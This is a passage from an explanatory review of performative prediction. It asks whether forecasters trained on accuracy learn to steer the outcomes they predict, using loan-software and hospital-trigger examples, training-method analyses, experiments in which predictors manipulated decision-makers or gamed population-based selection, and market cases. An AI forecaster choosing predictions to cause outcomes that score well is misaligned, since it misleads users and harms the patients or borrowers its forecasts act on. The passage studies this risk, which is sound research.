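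Gradient descent, which adjusts the forecast a little at a time, behaves differently. Hudson, citing earlier work by Bell and colleagues, describes it as fluctuating across the 70 percent threshold. Below the threshold the outcomes pull the forecast up toward 0.90, and above it they pull it down toward 0.20. Near 0.70 the downward pull is two and a half times as strong, because 0.70 is 0.50 away from one target and 0.20 away from the other. With small steps, the forecast therefore spends about two-sevenths of its time just above the threshold and five-sevenths just below. Average mortality is

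(5/7) × 0.90 + (2/7) × 0.20 = 0.70,

so the forecasts look right on average, although no single forecast ever is. The average loss is 0.21, compared with 0.13 for staying at exactly 0.70.

A predictor that never learned its influence would harm these patients less than one that learned to use it perfectly, because ordinary retraining accidentally leads to some of them receiving care, while under the best-scoring forecast none of them do.

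### Consumers that follow the rule imperfectly

How common such jumps are depends on who responds. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, study people who change their own inputs to get a better decision, for example by raising a credit score. Economic models usually assume that these people know the rule perfectly and respond in their own best interest. Each person then either moves exactly to the cutoff or doesn't move at all. The paper proves that a population of such people must either leave the distribution of scores unchanged or put a discontinuity in it.

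Real populations often show no discontinuity. The distribution of American credit scores in a 2003 dataset looked continuous, even though lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but there was no significant jump at the rounding points. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app rewarded people for appearing to be high earners. They changed their behaviour in roughly the right direction, but their responses varied a great deal, even after they had seen the app's exact formula.

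One of the paper's cases, New York's high school exit exams, did show jumps at the passing scores, because teachers who knew the cutoffs were nudging papers over them. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed the grading in 2012. The teachers knew the exact rule and had exact control over their response, and a program reading a forecast is in the same position. The model may therefore describe software fairly well, even though it describes most people badly.

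The model has a stable cutoff when everyone responds perfectly, but not when some randomly chosen people never respond, however few they are. In that case, retraining oscillates between two values. In the paper's simulations, the swings were already substantial when almost everyone still responded perfectly.

To remove the jump, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a *noisy response* model, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the distribution of responses changes by at most 1/(2σ) for each unit of change in the rule. Responses therefore change gradually as the rule changes, although the jump returns as σ shrinks to zero.

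The same device works for the hospital. Suppose the unit gives care when the forecast exceeds 0.70 plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The chance of death is then

R(p) = 0.90 − 0.70 Φ((p − 0.70)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula also describes a group of hospitals that each follow a fixed rule exactly but have triggers scattered around 0.70.

| σ | Self-consistent forecast | Repeated refitting | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of death at that forecast |
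|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Swings | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | Swings | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | Settles | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Any noise makes the response continuous, so by Simon's argument a self-consistent forecast exists. Retraining needs much more noise before it settles. The response's steepest slope is about 0.28/σ, which falls below 1 only when σ exceeds 0.28, a very large error for a rule about probabilities. Noise also limits the effect of the predictor's influence. With an exact trigger, the best-scoring forecast leaves every patient without care. At σ = 0.30, it is 0.04 below the self-consistent forecast and raises mortality by about 4 percentage points.

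### What a search for the optimum needs

Finding the optimal predictor requires measuring the loss after deployment, because existing records give no direct information about how another predictor would do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two families of methods.

*Derivative-free* methods deploy slightly altered versions of the current predictor, compare their losses and move in the direction that improved. They reliably reach the optimum if the deployed loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley with no ridges. One sufficient condition is that, for any two predictors and any fixed forecast, data from the predictor halfway between them gives no higher loss than an equal mixture of data from the two. The loan software violates this condition. Deploying 0.575, halfway between 0.20 and 0.95, brings a call every week and a risk of 0.95, whereas the mixture has a risk of 0.575. A fixed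 forecast of 0.20 therefore has a higher loss on the halfway predictor's data than on the mixture.

In the loan example, any small change from a forecast of 0.20 makes the loss worse. All other forecasts up to about 0.61 score worse than 0.20, so a derivative-free search starting at 0.20 would have to try a change of more than 0.41 to reduce the loss.

The hospital's loss also jumps, but small steps lead a search close to the optimum from either side. The loss falls steadily as the forecast rises to 0.70, jumps up, and then keeps rising. A search that starts at 0.50 moves up toward 0.70, and one that starts at 0.90 moves down toward it and finds a sudden improvement when it crosses. A self-negating trigger can therefore be easy to exploit for a method that compares deployed losses, even though it makes retraining swing. The lender's self-fulfilling trigger gives retraining two stable points,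 but a search that starts near the worse one must pass through higher losses to reach the better one.

*Bandit* methods, in which a learner finds out an option's payoff only by trying it, explore more widely. In the version that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the learner sees the outcomes that follow each deployment as well as the score. It can therefore calculate how any other predictor would have scored on those outcomes, and only has to allow for how deploying that predictor would change them. If the map has sensitivity ε, and the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, that allowance is at most Lε times the distance between the deployed predictor and the other one.

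With human readers, L is 1 and the sensitivity ε is 0.04. After enough weeks of publishing 0.20, the learner can calculate that 0.95 would have had a loss of 0.7225 on those weeks, and that influence could lower this by at most 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03. It can therefore reject 0.95 without ever publishing it. With the software, a learner that used a sensitivity of 0.04 would wrongly reject 0.95 for the same reason. It would try 0.95 only if it used a sensitivity above 0.75.

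So the method needs a correct limit on the influence before measuring it, and a trigger has no such limit for forecasts that lie close together. The method's guarantee also weakens as predictors gain parameters. The total excess loss over T deployments can grow as fast as T to the power (d + 1)/(d + 2), where d can be as large as the number of parameters. The exponent is two-thirds when d is one, but when d is a million it is so close to 1 that the guarantee allows the total excess loss to grow almost in proportion to the number of deployments.

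A learner that assumes a particular form for the response can do much better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Lin and Zrnic, who find that when data are scarce, even a somewhat wrong model of the response can beat a search that assumes no structure. For the loan software, the right form has only three unknowns: the trigger, the risk below it and the risk above it. This is an advantage of a fixed rule, but only for a learner whose designers or earlier training have already supplied the idea of a trigger.

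### How far the best-scoring forecast strays from the truth

For a smooth response and the Brier loss, a short calculation gives the error of the best-scoring forecast. The expected loss is p² − 2pR(p) + R(p). Setting its derivative to zero gives

p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½),

where R′ is the slope of the response. The left side is the error of the forecast. If the response is self-fulfilling, the slope is positive and the best-scoring forecast is more extreme than the truth. If the response is self-negating, it is closer to one half than the truth is. Either way, the error is at most half the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes and any strictly proper scoring rule whose underlying functions are differentiable.

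The theorem limits the error to half the slope, but the slope at a trigger is infinite, so the theorem sets no limit there. The error is 0.20 in the hospital example and 0.28 in the payment-holiday version of the loan, where publishing 0.30 cuts the risk to 0.02. The direction of the error still matches the formula, since both triggers are self-negating and both forecasts are closer to one half than the truth is.

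A different scoring rule can reduce the error when there are two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the response has a known maximum slope, some proper scoring rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as one likes. However, the rule penalizes the same error very differently depending on the forecast. For a maximum slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01 in the paper's measure of distance, their rule penalizes an error near a forecast of two-thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee is uneven to some degree, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks.

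With three or more outcomes, such as paid on time, paid late and never paid, the guarantee is impossible. For any proper scoring rule, some response within the allowed slope makes every best-scoring forecast inaccurate. When the allowed slope is small, the error is at least proportional to it. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the best-scoring forecast under the quadratic score was on average 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the nearest self-consistent forecast. These are toy models with fairly strong influence, but they suggest that the errors aren't limited to contrived examples.

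No scoring rule can make the hospital's forecast accurate, because no forecast is self-consistent given how the unit responds. The two-outcome guarantee doesn't apply, since it requires a limit on how steeply the outcome's probability changes with the forecast, and a trigger makes that probability jump. For an accurate forecast to exist, the unit would have to change how it responds.

### What the learnability theorems cover

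Several recent theorems concern whether a learner can succeed when its predictions change the outcomes. Their definitions of success differ, and a trigger satisfies the assumptions of only some of them.

Perdomo's 2025 result on social events assumes nothing about how outcomes respond to forecasts, so it covers every trigger. It guarantees calibrated forecasts, which can exist even when no forecast is self-consistent, as in the hospital example. A predictor that publishes 0.70 five times in seven and 0.701 twice in seven is calibrated when forecasts that round to 0.70 are grouped together, because 70 percent of those patients die. But its forecasts are not useful for any particular patient, whose chance of death is always either 0.90 or 0.20. The guarantee also does not move the predictor toward the forecast with the lowest loss.

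Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, do aim for the lowest loss. A family of classifiers is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if, given enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the family's best classifier with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In their main setting, the classifier publishes a yes-or-no label, and each label changes the outcome's probability by its own linear formula. They prove that any family that is PAC-learnable without this effect is also PAC-learnable with it, from data collected before deployment.

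This result applies exactly to a trigger, because a label already jumps from one value to another. Suppose the lender's software demands collateral from every borrower labelled "high risk", and this sets the borrower's risk of missing the payment to 95 percent, whatever it was before. A "low risk" label leaves the risk unchanged. A "high risk" label is then wrong 5 percent of the time, and a "low risk" label is wrong as often as the borrower would have missed the payment anyway. The most accurate classifier therefore labels every borrower whose original risk is above 5 percent as "high risk". Without the lender's software, the cutoff would be 50 percent.

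The theorem assumes that the learner has the formula for the effect, exactly or approximately. Learning is impossible if the shift can be arbitrary, as the paper notes. The result therefore shows that a learner who knows the trigger's effect can exploit it using ordinary records, but leaves open how the learner would come to know that effect.

The bounds in *Performative Learning Theory* don't cover the lender's trigger because they assume a continuous reaction. The most pessimistic recent result comes from Mahrous and Di Pietro, who study *conformal prediction*, a method that publishes a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, say 90 percent. They want this guarantee to hold at a stable predictor, and they assume that one exists and that the map's sensitivity, here L, is finite. When L is below 1, the data required grow by a factor of about 1/(1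 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite amount of data can guarantee both the chosen frequency and a set that ever excludes an outcome.

The proof uses two worlds that look almost the same. In the first, the outcome's probability is always the forecast plus 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.99. In the second, it is the forecast minus 0.01, down to a minimum of 0.01. Whatever the predictor publishes, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.02. But the only stable forecast is 0.99 in the first world and 0.01 in the second, so a useful prediction set has to contain one outcome in the first world and the opposite outcome in the second. With enough data, a learner could tell these two worlds apart. But for any amount of data fixed in advance, the shift can be made small enough that the learner can't do so reliably, and a smaller shift puts the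 stable forecasts further apart.

The loan software fails the condition L < 1, so the positive half of this theorem doesn't apply to it. The negative half is about the worst case, in which the response stays close to the forecast everywhere, so each forecast nearly confirms itself and the data hardly distinguish one world from the other. The software is a trigger, so its response is instead flat on both sides of a large jump. If a learner publishes both 0.20 and 0.95, about eight weeks of each are enough to tell whether the software acts.

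## Which training procedures would pick the influence up?

An analyst with about eight weeks of records for each forecast could tell that publishing 0.95 changes what the borrower does. A training procedure with the same records might not learn this, because what it learns depends on how its update compares forecasts. It can score 0.95 and 0.20 on the same payments, which leaves out the forecast's effect on them, or it can score each on the payments that followed it, which includes that effect.

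The expected Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and R, the risk of a missed payment, plus R(1 − R). The second term cancels when both forecasts are scored against the same R, so only accuracy affects the comparison. But if each forecast is scored against the risk it brought about, the second term is smaller for the 0.95 forecast, and the comparison also includes what that forecast gained by influencing the risk.

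### Fitting to past data

On records from before the lender installed its software, a forecast of 0.20 scores far better than 0.95. The new predictor's forecasts during training can't change payments that people made or missed years ago, so the update can't reward a forecast for causing an outcome, and the predictor learns to publish 0.20.

Most published methods for training language models to forecast work this way, although they use reinforcement learning, in which a program samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The events being forecast are already over, so the model's answers cannot affect them. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and related news headlines. It matched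 or beat OpenAI's much larger o1 model in accuracy, and its simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket returned over 10 percent.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work used a training set of over 110,000 resolved Polymarket events. It also describes a system from the forecasting company Mantic, which trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions. Both systems used the Brier loss as the reward and collected the evidence before training began.

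Newer systems let the model do its own research during training but keep the events in the past. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, while filters were meant to block anything published after each question's cutoff date. Training reduced the model's searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, but it couldn't change how any of the events turned out.

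*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has a model forecast the same event on several successive dates, with an optional notebook for carrying notes from one date to the next. The evidence follows the historical record, whatever the model forecast earlier. All these systems therefore train on a world with a flat response function, where forecasts don't change what happens. In that world, a model would find it no easier to learn about a lender with a fast, exact trigger than about a group of inattentive loan officers.

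### Periodic retraining

Retraining exposes the predictor to some of its own influence, because the new records include payments that followed its forecasts. But each refit scores every candidate forecast on the same payments, so the lower loss at 0.95 still does not move the predictor toward that forecast.

The online essay *Predictors as Agents* originally argued otherwise, claiming that a sufficiently powerful predictor would pick whichever self-fulfilling prediction was easier to get right. In its example, Bob works at an AI lab, suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him, and asks a predictive model what she will do. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him.

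The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model makes one of two self-fulfilling predictions 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The two results then occur in that ratio, and a model fitted to the data reproduces it. If the rarer result is easier to predict in detail, training improves the model's predictions of those details without making the result more common. In the retraction, the author expects any drift to favour the prediction that is already more common, or simpler for the model to represent.

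The same reasoning applies to the loan example. Suppose a predictor publishes 0.20 in seven weeks out of ten and 0.95 in the other three. The outcomes will confirm both numbers, provided the predictor's model distinguishes the two kinds of week, so fitting doesn't push it toward 0.95.

### On-policy reinforcement learning

*On-policy training* uses the outcomes that followed the predictor's own published forecasts. In REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992, the loan predictor would draw each week's forecast from a probability distribution, publish it, and wait for Friday. The update would then make that forecast more or less likely according to its score. This method needs no model of the lender. The payment depends on the forecast and the score depends on the payment, so over many weeks a forecast of 0.95 becomes more likely because it scores higher on average.

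Regardless of sample size, the consumer's speed affects whether a predictor can learn its influence from the current round's score. Many learners are *myopic*, meaning that their updates use only that score, so they normally don't capture effects that arrive later. Here, the lender's software acts and the borrower misses the payment before the predictor gets its score for the week, so a myopic update captures the effect. If the collateral call did its damage a month later, the update would assign the missed payment to the forecast published the week it was missed, instead of the one that prompted the call.

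The predictor also has to publish forecasts well above the trigger. If its forecasts scatter around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, most of the few that cross the trigger land just above 0.30, where the expected loss is roughly 0.45. REINFORCE would then respond to the predictor's influence only by training it to stay away from the trigger. A language model is less confined to a narrow range, because it writes its forecast as text and can produce "95%" in one attempt and "20%" in the next.

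Han and colleagues built what may be the published system most similar to an on-policy loan predictor. At 20:00 each day, their system gives a language model 500 questions about events due to resolve the next day. The model searches the web at least once and gives a probability. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the answers, computes the Brier loss and updates the model. Over eight days, three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

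The model forecasts the events before they happen, so its forecasts could in principle affect them. However, the paper describes storing the forecasts, not publishing them, and many of the questions concern things no reader could change, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. The gains are therefore evidence that delayed outcomes can train a forecaster, but not evidence for or against steering.

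If someone did publish the forecasts, the one-day cycle would favour fast consumers. A program that acted within minutes could affect the next evening's answer, but an effect that took a week to appear would never enter training. The system discarded questions that had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, which were about 36 percent of the total on average.

Han and colleagues use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which would hide much of the incentive even then. The model makes four separate forecasts for each question, and the update depends on how each forecast's score compares with the average of the four. An event happens only once, so all four forecasts are scored against the same outcome.

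We can apply this to the loan by having the system publish one of the four forecasts at random. If it publishes 0.95, the borrower probably misses the payment, and any attempt with that forecast scores well. Attempts with a forecast of 0.20 score badly, although the borrower would probably have paid if the system had published 0.20. The term R(1 − R), which contains the gain from steering, is the same for all four attempts, so it drops out of the comparison.

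The table gives the average advantage of 0.95 over 0.20 in each kind of comparison. A positive number means that the update favours 0.95.

| Share of forecasts at 0.95 | Records from before the software | One outcome for both forecasts | A separate outcome for each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.56 | −0.45 | +0.11 |
| 30% | −0.56 | −0.23 | +0.11 |
| 50% | −0.56 | 0 | +0.11 |
| 90% | −0.56 | +0.45 | +0.11 |

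When all forecasts share one outcome, training reinforces whichever forecast is already more common, much as retraining does. GRPO usually divides each score by the spread within its group as well. With groups of four, this moves the tipping point from 50 percent to about 31 percent, but a predictor that starts near 0.20 still stays there. Scoring each forecast on its own outcome favours 0.95 from any starting mix, though the predictor learns slowly about forecasts it rarely tries.

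Publishing a combined forecast would reduce the exposure further. Turtel and colleagues take the median of several sampled predictions when they use their model. If each prediction is 0.95 with probability 0.1 and 0.20 otherwise, the median of five is 0.95 less than 1 percent of the time.

A live stream of questions doesn't always mean on-policy training. Echo, a 2026 system from UniPat AI described by Han and colleagues, forecasts live events but takes its reward from a rubric that grades the reasoning. A forecast could change the event without changing that reward. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) also generate daily questions about events that resolve the next day. Their system searches for evidence while a question is open and saves what it finds. After the answer is known, the forecasting component trains repeatedly on that evidence.

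Chen and colleagues adopted this split partly to block a different kind of influence. A model that trains on its own searches might learn to produce evidence that already contains the answer, and they note that a model trained on fixed evidence "cannot influence what it sees". The repeated training also can't influence the outcomes, because they are already known, so the method is closer to fitting past data than its daily cycle suggests.

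None of these papers describes a system that published forecasts to people or programs able to affect the events and then trained on what happened. A paper can still accurately call its training *on-policy*, because in its ordinary technical sense the term only requires a model to train on its own sampled answers.

### Selection among trained predictors

Suppose a company runs two finished loan predictors, each with its own borrower. One always publishes 0.20 and the other always publishes 0.95. After ten weeks, the predictor that publishes 0.95 has the lower total loss about 91 percent of the time. If the company keeps whichever predictor has the lower loss, it has selected for influence without changing any parameter.

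Whether the comparison rewards steering depends on how the company runs it. If the company publishes only its current predictor's forecasts and scores both predictors on the same payments, they share an outcome and the gain from steering cancels again. In a live trial where each predictor serves its own customers, the outcomes are separate, so the gain does not cancel.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ran the main experiments on selection in 2020, comparing ordinary training with *population-based training*, the side-by-side selection described earlier. After each interval, the program replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent of learners with copies from the best 20 percent, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Because the program copies parameters as well as settings, it can directly spread a forecast that scores well for the wrong reason.

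In their supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers every round, both with an average of zero. The loss is the squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the second forecast is above 0.5, the first number has no variance in the next round, so it becomes perfectly predictable. This rule is a deterministic trigger, like the lender's software, but it acts one round later.

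Using the trigger increases the loss now and reduces it later. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an average total loss of 2. Holding the second forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss on the second number but eliminates the loss of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

Plain gradient descent kept its forecasts near zero, which counted as passing the test. Each update moves a forecast toward the number it was meant to predict, and the update for the second forecast doesn't depend on the next round's error on the first. Population-based training often failed when the population was large. More learners made it more likely that one would stray above 0.5, and shorter intervals between selection steps created more chances for that learner to be copied.

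Large updates can produce such strays. If each update moves the second forecast a fraction a of the way toward the latest number, the forecast varies around zero with variance a/(2 − a). It exceeds 0.5 about once in three million rounds at a = 0.02, and about once in fifteen at a = 0.2. A learner with large updates therefore crosses the trigger by accident quite often, and selection can then favour it.

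The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the reward in the current round but takes a full point off the reward in the next.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues made the learners myopic, so they were meant to defect. Learners trained with plain REINFORCE did defect, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

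This happened even when selection took place after every round, which is surprising because selection then depends on only one round's reward. The paper's explanation is that a learner's policy changes slowly, so a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier move. To separate this from the effect of a longer horizon, the paper used REINFORCE as the outer selection step. REINFORCE adjusted the policy by total reward over the interval and produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

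Another control used Q-learning with no outer selection step. Q-learning keeps an average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. In three of the five runs in the main text, the learner cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It had tried each action mostly during stretches of that same action, and rewards were higher during stretches of cooperation, so its averages mixed the effects of the current and previous moves.

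The appendix makes this result look weaker. Of the full set of 30 runs, 10 ended in cooperation, and all 10 started with an invented memory of a bad reward for defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without this kind of start, the learner always defected. However, the failure persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds, so it wasn't just slow early learning.

In both tests, the benefit arrives one round late. An instant reaction wouldn't have helped plain gradient descent find the benefit in the supervised test, because the update would still treat the target as given. It would matter a great deal for myopic REINFORCE, because the benefit would then be part of the reward the learner was already using. Neither test included an instant reaction. The supervised responder was always deterministic, so the experiments also can't show whether a noisier one would have kept the learners from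 picking up the influence.

The paper's third experiment simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click and places one at the top of the page. The user becomes more interested in that article's topic, and more or less likely to come back depending on how much the topic already interested them. Training rewards the network only for predicting clicks, not for changing its audience.

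The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 networks each, with and without population-based training. Selecting networks by accuracy every ten steps made them accurate sooner, but also made the audience change faster. In typical runs, a single type of user dominated after a few hundred steps. Users' interests also drifted further overall with selection.

Faster learning alone might produce faster drift, so the paper also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. The networks under selection caused less change than the others below 60 percent accuracy and more above it. The paper suggests that only fairly good predictors pick up the incentive. This is plausible, but the 60 percent figure is specific to this simulation and wouldn't apply to a bank. The pattern also depended on the simulator's settings. It held when user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than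 interests. The simulated users changed by a fixed formula in every run, so this experiment didn't vary the consumer either.

### Passing a gradient through the decision

If engineers have a model of how the reader will respond, they can also calculate how a small change in the forecast would change the decision, and include that effect in the training update. Hudson did this in a simulation mainly meant to test a remedy, joint scoring of competing predictors.

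A decision-maker in the simulation chooses among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. The predictor receives eight numbers describing the situation and forecasts the outcomes of every action. The decision-maker has randomly generated preferences and picks an action by *softmax*, a rule that makes better-looking actions more likely to be chosen but never certain. Only the forecast for the action taken is scored, so a predictor can improve its score by making hard-to-predict actions look bad.

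Without the remedy, the predictor learned to do that. Its accuracy on the chosen action rose higher than under any other method. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same point, but kept improving under joint scoring. Hudson describes a feedback loop in which the worse the forecast for an action is, the more the predictor gains by keeping the decision-maker away from it, and the less training corrects the forecast.

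When Hudson removed the gradient path from a predictor that had already learned to manipulate, the manipulation declined. He compares removing the path to training on historical data. But pretraining on historical data made no major difference to the results while the path was in place.

These experiments show clearly what a predictor does when its update contains the effect of its forecasts. They can't show that an ordinary training run would contain it, because Hudson put it there. They also don't test the advantage of a deterministic consumer, and the softmax rule was probably essential to the method. For the loan, the derivative of the expected loss is

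2(p − R) + R′(1 − 2p),

where R′ is the slope of the response. At p = 0.20 the first term is zero for both kinds of reader. With human readers R′ is 0.04, so the gradient is 0.024 and nudges the forecast slightly down. With the software R′ is zero, and so is the gradient. This method would find the loan officers' tiny effect and miss the software's huge one.

Replacing the trigger with a smooth approximation would give the software a slope, but near 0.20 the update would push the forecast down, away from 0.95. This is because raising the risk slightly brings it closer to one half, where outcomes are harder to predict.

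### Predictors that work out their own effect

Hudson also lists four ways that influence could arise when nobody builds a gradient path:

- The predictor searches over possible forecasts and chooses by expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among predictors, such as population-based training or economic competition.
- A predictor trained only on historical data generalises badly when it moves to a setting where it knows it can affect the outcome.
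- Developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates.

Competition between companies would work like the trial with two loan predictors. If lenders choose a supplier by its record with its own customers, a supplier whose predictor publishes 0.95 can win business even though every supplier trained on past data. But such training would tend to make every predictor publish 0.20, so this could happen only if some supplier first got these borrowers badly wrong.

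The forecaster in Chen and colleagues' system is a small example of learning without parameter updates. A language model turns records of past forecasts into written lessons, which the forecaster consults later. Lessons from up to 262 records lowered the forecaster's Brier loss from 0.135 to 0.122. In the loan example, one line noting that forecasts of 0.30 or more trigger a collateral call would describe the whole effect. But the component that evaluates the records doesn't receive the events' outcomes, so it can't attribute an outcome to a forecast.

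Search would pick the influence up most directly. A predictor that had read the lender's contract could work out that any forecast of 0.30 or more leads to a risk of 0.95. It could then compare the expected losses from forecasting 0.20 and 0.95, and publish 0.95 in its first week, even though it had never crossed the trigger before. This calculation is easier with a published fixed rule than with a loan officer's judgement. The withdrawal of *Predictors as Agents* doesn't cover this case, because it concerns a model that matches its data, not one that compares the scores of possible forecasts.

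A predictor's ability to model its effect on the outcome is separate from its ability to choose predictions by score, though. It could model the contract perfectly and still choose only for whether the published number comes true. In the loan example, that criterion would not favor 0.95 over 0.20, because both come true.

Training on resolved questions can't show whether a predictor reports its beliefs or chooses the forecast that will score best. When forecasts don't affect events, both habits produce the same number, so they earn the same reward on every Polymarket question in the training set. The results differ only when somebody connects the predictor to a consumer that acts on its forecasts. Neither Hudson's experiments nor those of Krueger and colleagues trained a predictor entirely on fixed outcomes and then tested it with such a consumer.

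## Have learning systems exploited predictable machine responders?

There seems to be no documented case of a forecaster scored on accuracy learning to exploit programs that read its forecasts. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because hardly anyone seems to have trained a forecaster on events that its own published forecasts could affect. A case would also be easy to miss, since the forecaster would look accurate.

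The nearest cases come from markets and from chatbots trained on users' approval. In all of them the learner was rewarded for something other than accuracy, but they show how easily a learner can find and use the rule a responder follows.

### A market maker that moved too easily

In late 2007, two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other noticed the same weakness in a program that quoted prices on the Oslo stock exchange. The program was a market maker run by Timber Hill, a brokerage specialising in automated trading. It offered both to buy and to sell a share throughout the day so that Timber Hill could earn the difference between the two prices. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the traders' criminal case, Norges Høyesterett (2012), the program raised both prices after someone bought from it and lowered both after someone sold to it, however few shares changed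 hands.

An invented example shows why this was expensive. Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade, and will trade up to 1,000 shares at a time. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then 10 each at 102, 103 and 104. The program now buys at 103, so the trader sells 1,000 shares at that price and the other 30 at 102, for a profit of 1,970 kroner before fees. If the program had moved its prices by 1 krone per 1,000 shares traded, the same sequence would have lost the trader about 1,060 kroner.

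The charges covered 42 instances of this pattern, or its mirror image, by one trader and 30 by the other. Together the traders made about 400,000 kroner before fees, or roughly 5,500 per instance, although they sometimes lost money. The program answered each trade automatically, and a full sequence usually took a few minutes. Information Age quoted one trader on how he learned the rule: "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." This is consistent with the estimate that the loan software's effect shows up after about eight weeks of each forecast.

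The traders also chose shares that few other people were trading. *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation from Norway's financial regulator, reports that only three exchange members took part in the suspicious trading and that they usually accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the volume. The court noted that the traders had to work quickly, before anyone else could disturb the price. The fixed rule was easy to exploit partly because little else affected the quotes.

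The judges agreed that the trades met the statutory definition of market manipulation, but acquitted the traders by three votes to two. The majority had some doubt about acquitting. It gave weight to the openness and small scale of the trades, and was reluctant to use criminal law against investors who adapt to a pre-programmed trading pattern. It also said that a firm may sensibly accept such losses if a better program would cost more.

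Justice Tønder's dissent is more relevant to learnability. Tønder thought a human trader would soon have realised that quoting this way kept losing money. The program couldn't correct itself, so the two men could continue for months until the people in charge of it found out. Timber Hill eventually stopped adjusting its prices this way.

Here people did the learning, and they suspected early on that they were dealing with a program. Their search was also easier than the loan predictor's would be, because any purchase moved Timber Hill's prices, so ordinary trading revealed the rule. The loan software, by contrast, does nothing until a forecast reaches 0.30.

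### Sellers who lead their rivals' prices upward

Many sellers on Amazon let programs set their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites a report that by 2018 the average product's price there was changing every ten minutes. A common rule is to charge slightly less than the cheapest rival, down to a minimum the seller chooses. Amazon notifies the programs almost immediately when a competing offer changes. On one listing for a running shoe, two sellers took about three to four minutes on average to react to each other.

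Two programs that always undercut the cheapest competitor soon push each other down to their minimum prices. Repricing companies responded with "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow. If the seller jumps from $16 to $24, a rival's program that always charges one cent less than the cheapest competitor moves up to $23.99, and the price war starts again from there.

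*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that firms cut their prices by about 17 percent when they began using repricing tools, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. When a seller adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, its competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent.

One repricing company's system sometimes became overloaded and skipped scheduled resets. Competitors charged more on days when the resets went through than on days when they didn't, which is fairly good evidence that the resets caused the increase. Because the skips were accidental, the comparison helps rule out the possibility that sellers might choose resetting where prices were about to rise anyway.

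These programs applied rules that people had devised, so again most of the learning happened outside the software. Resetting also hadn't spread far, since the price cycles it creates were still relatively rare.

Sellers could experiment with high prices at little cost when few people were shopping. Daily resets clustered around 4 a.m. Chicago time. A forecaster scored by the Brier loss has no comparable time to experiment, because a bad forecast receives the same penalty whenever the forecaster publishes it.

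German petrol stations offer a rough field comparison between automated and other responders. Assad and colleagues studied how margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, changed after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* puts the increase at 28 percent and reports no change at stations without a local competitor. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) cites the same research but puts the increase at 38 percent.

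We would expect this pattern if an algorithm gains from facing a rival that reacts quickly and consistently. But we can't tell from margins which rules the programs followed or whether either program learned the other's. Stations also chose whether to adopt a program, so the places where both did may have differed in other ways.

### Programs that learn against other programs

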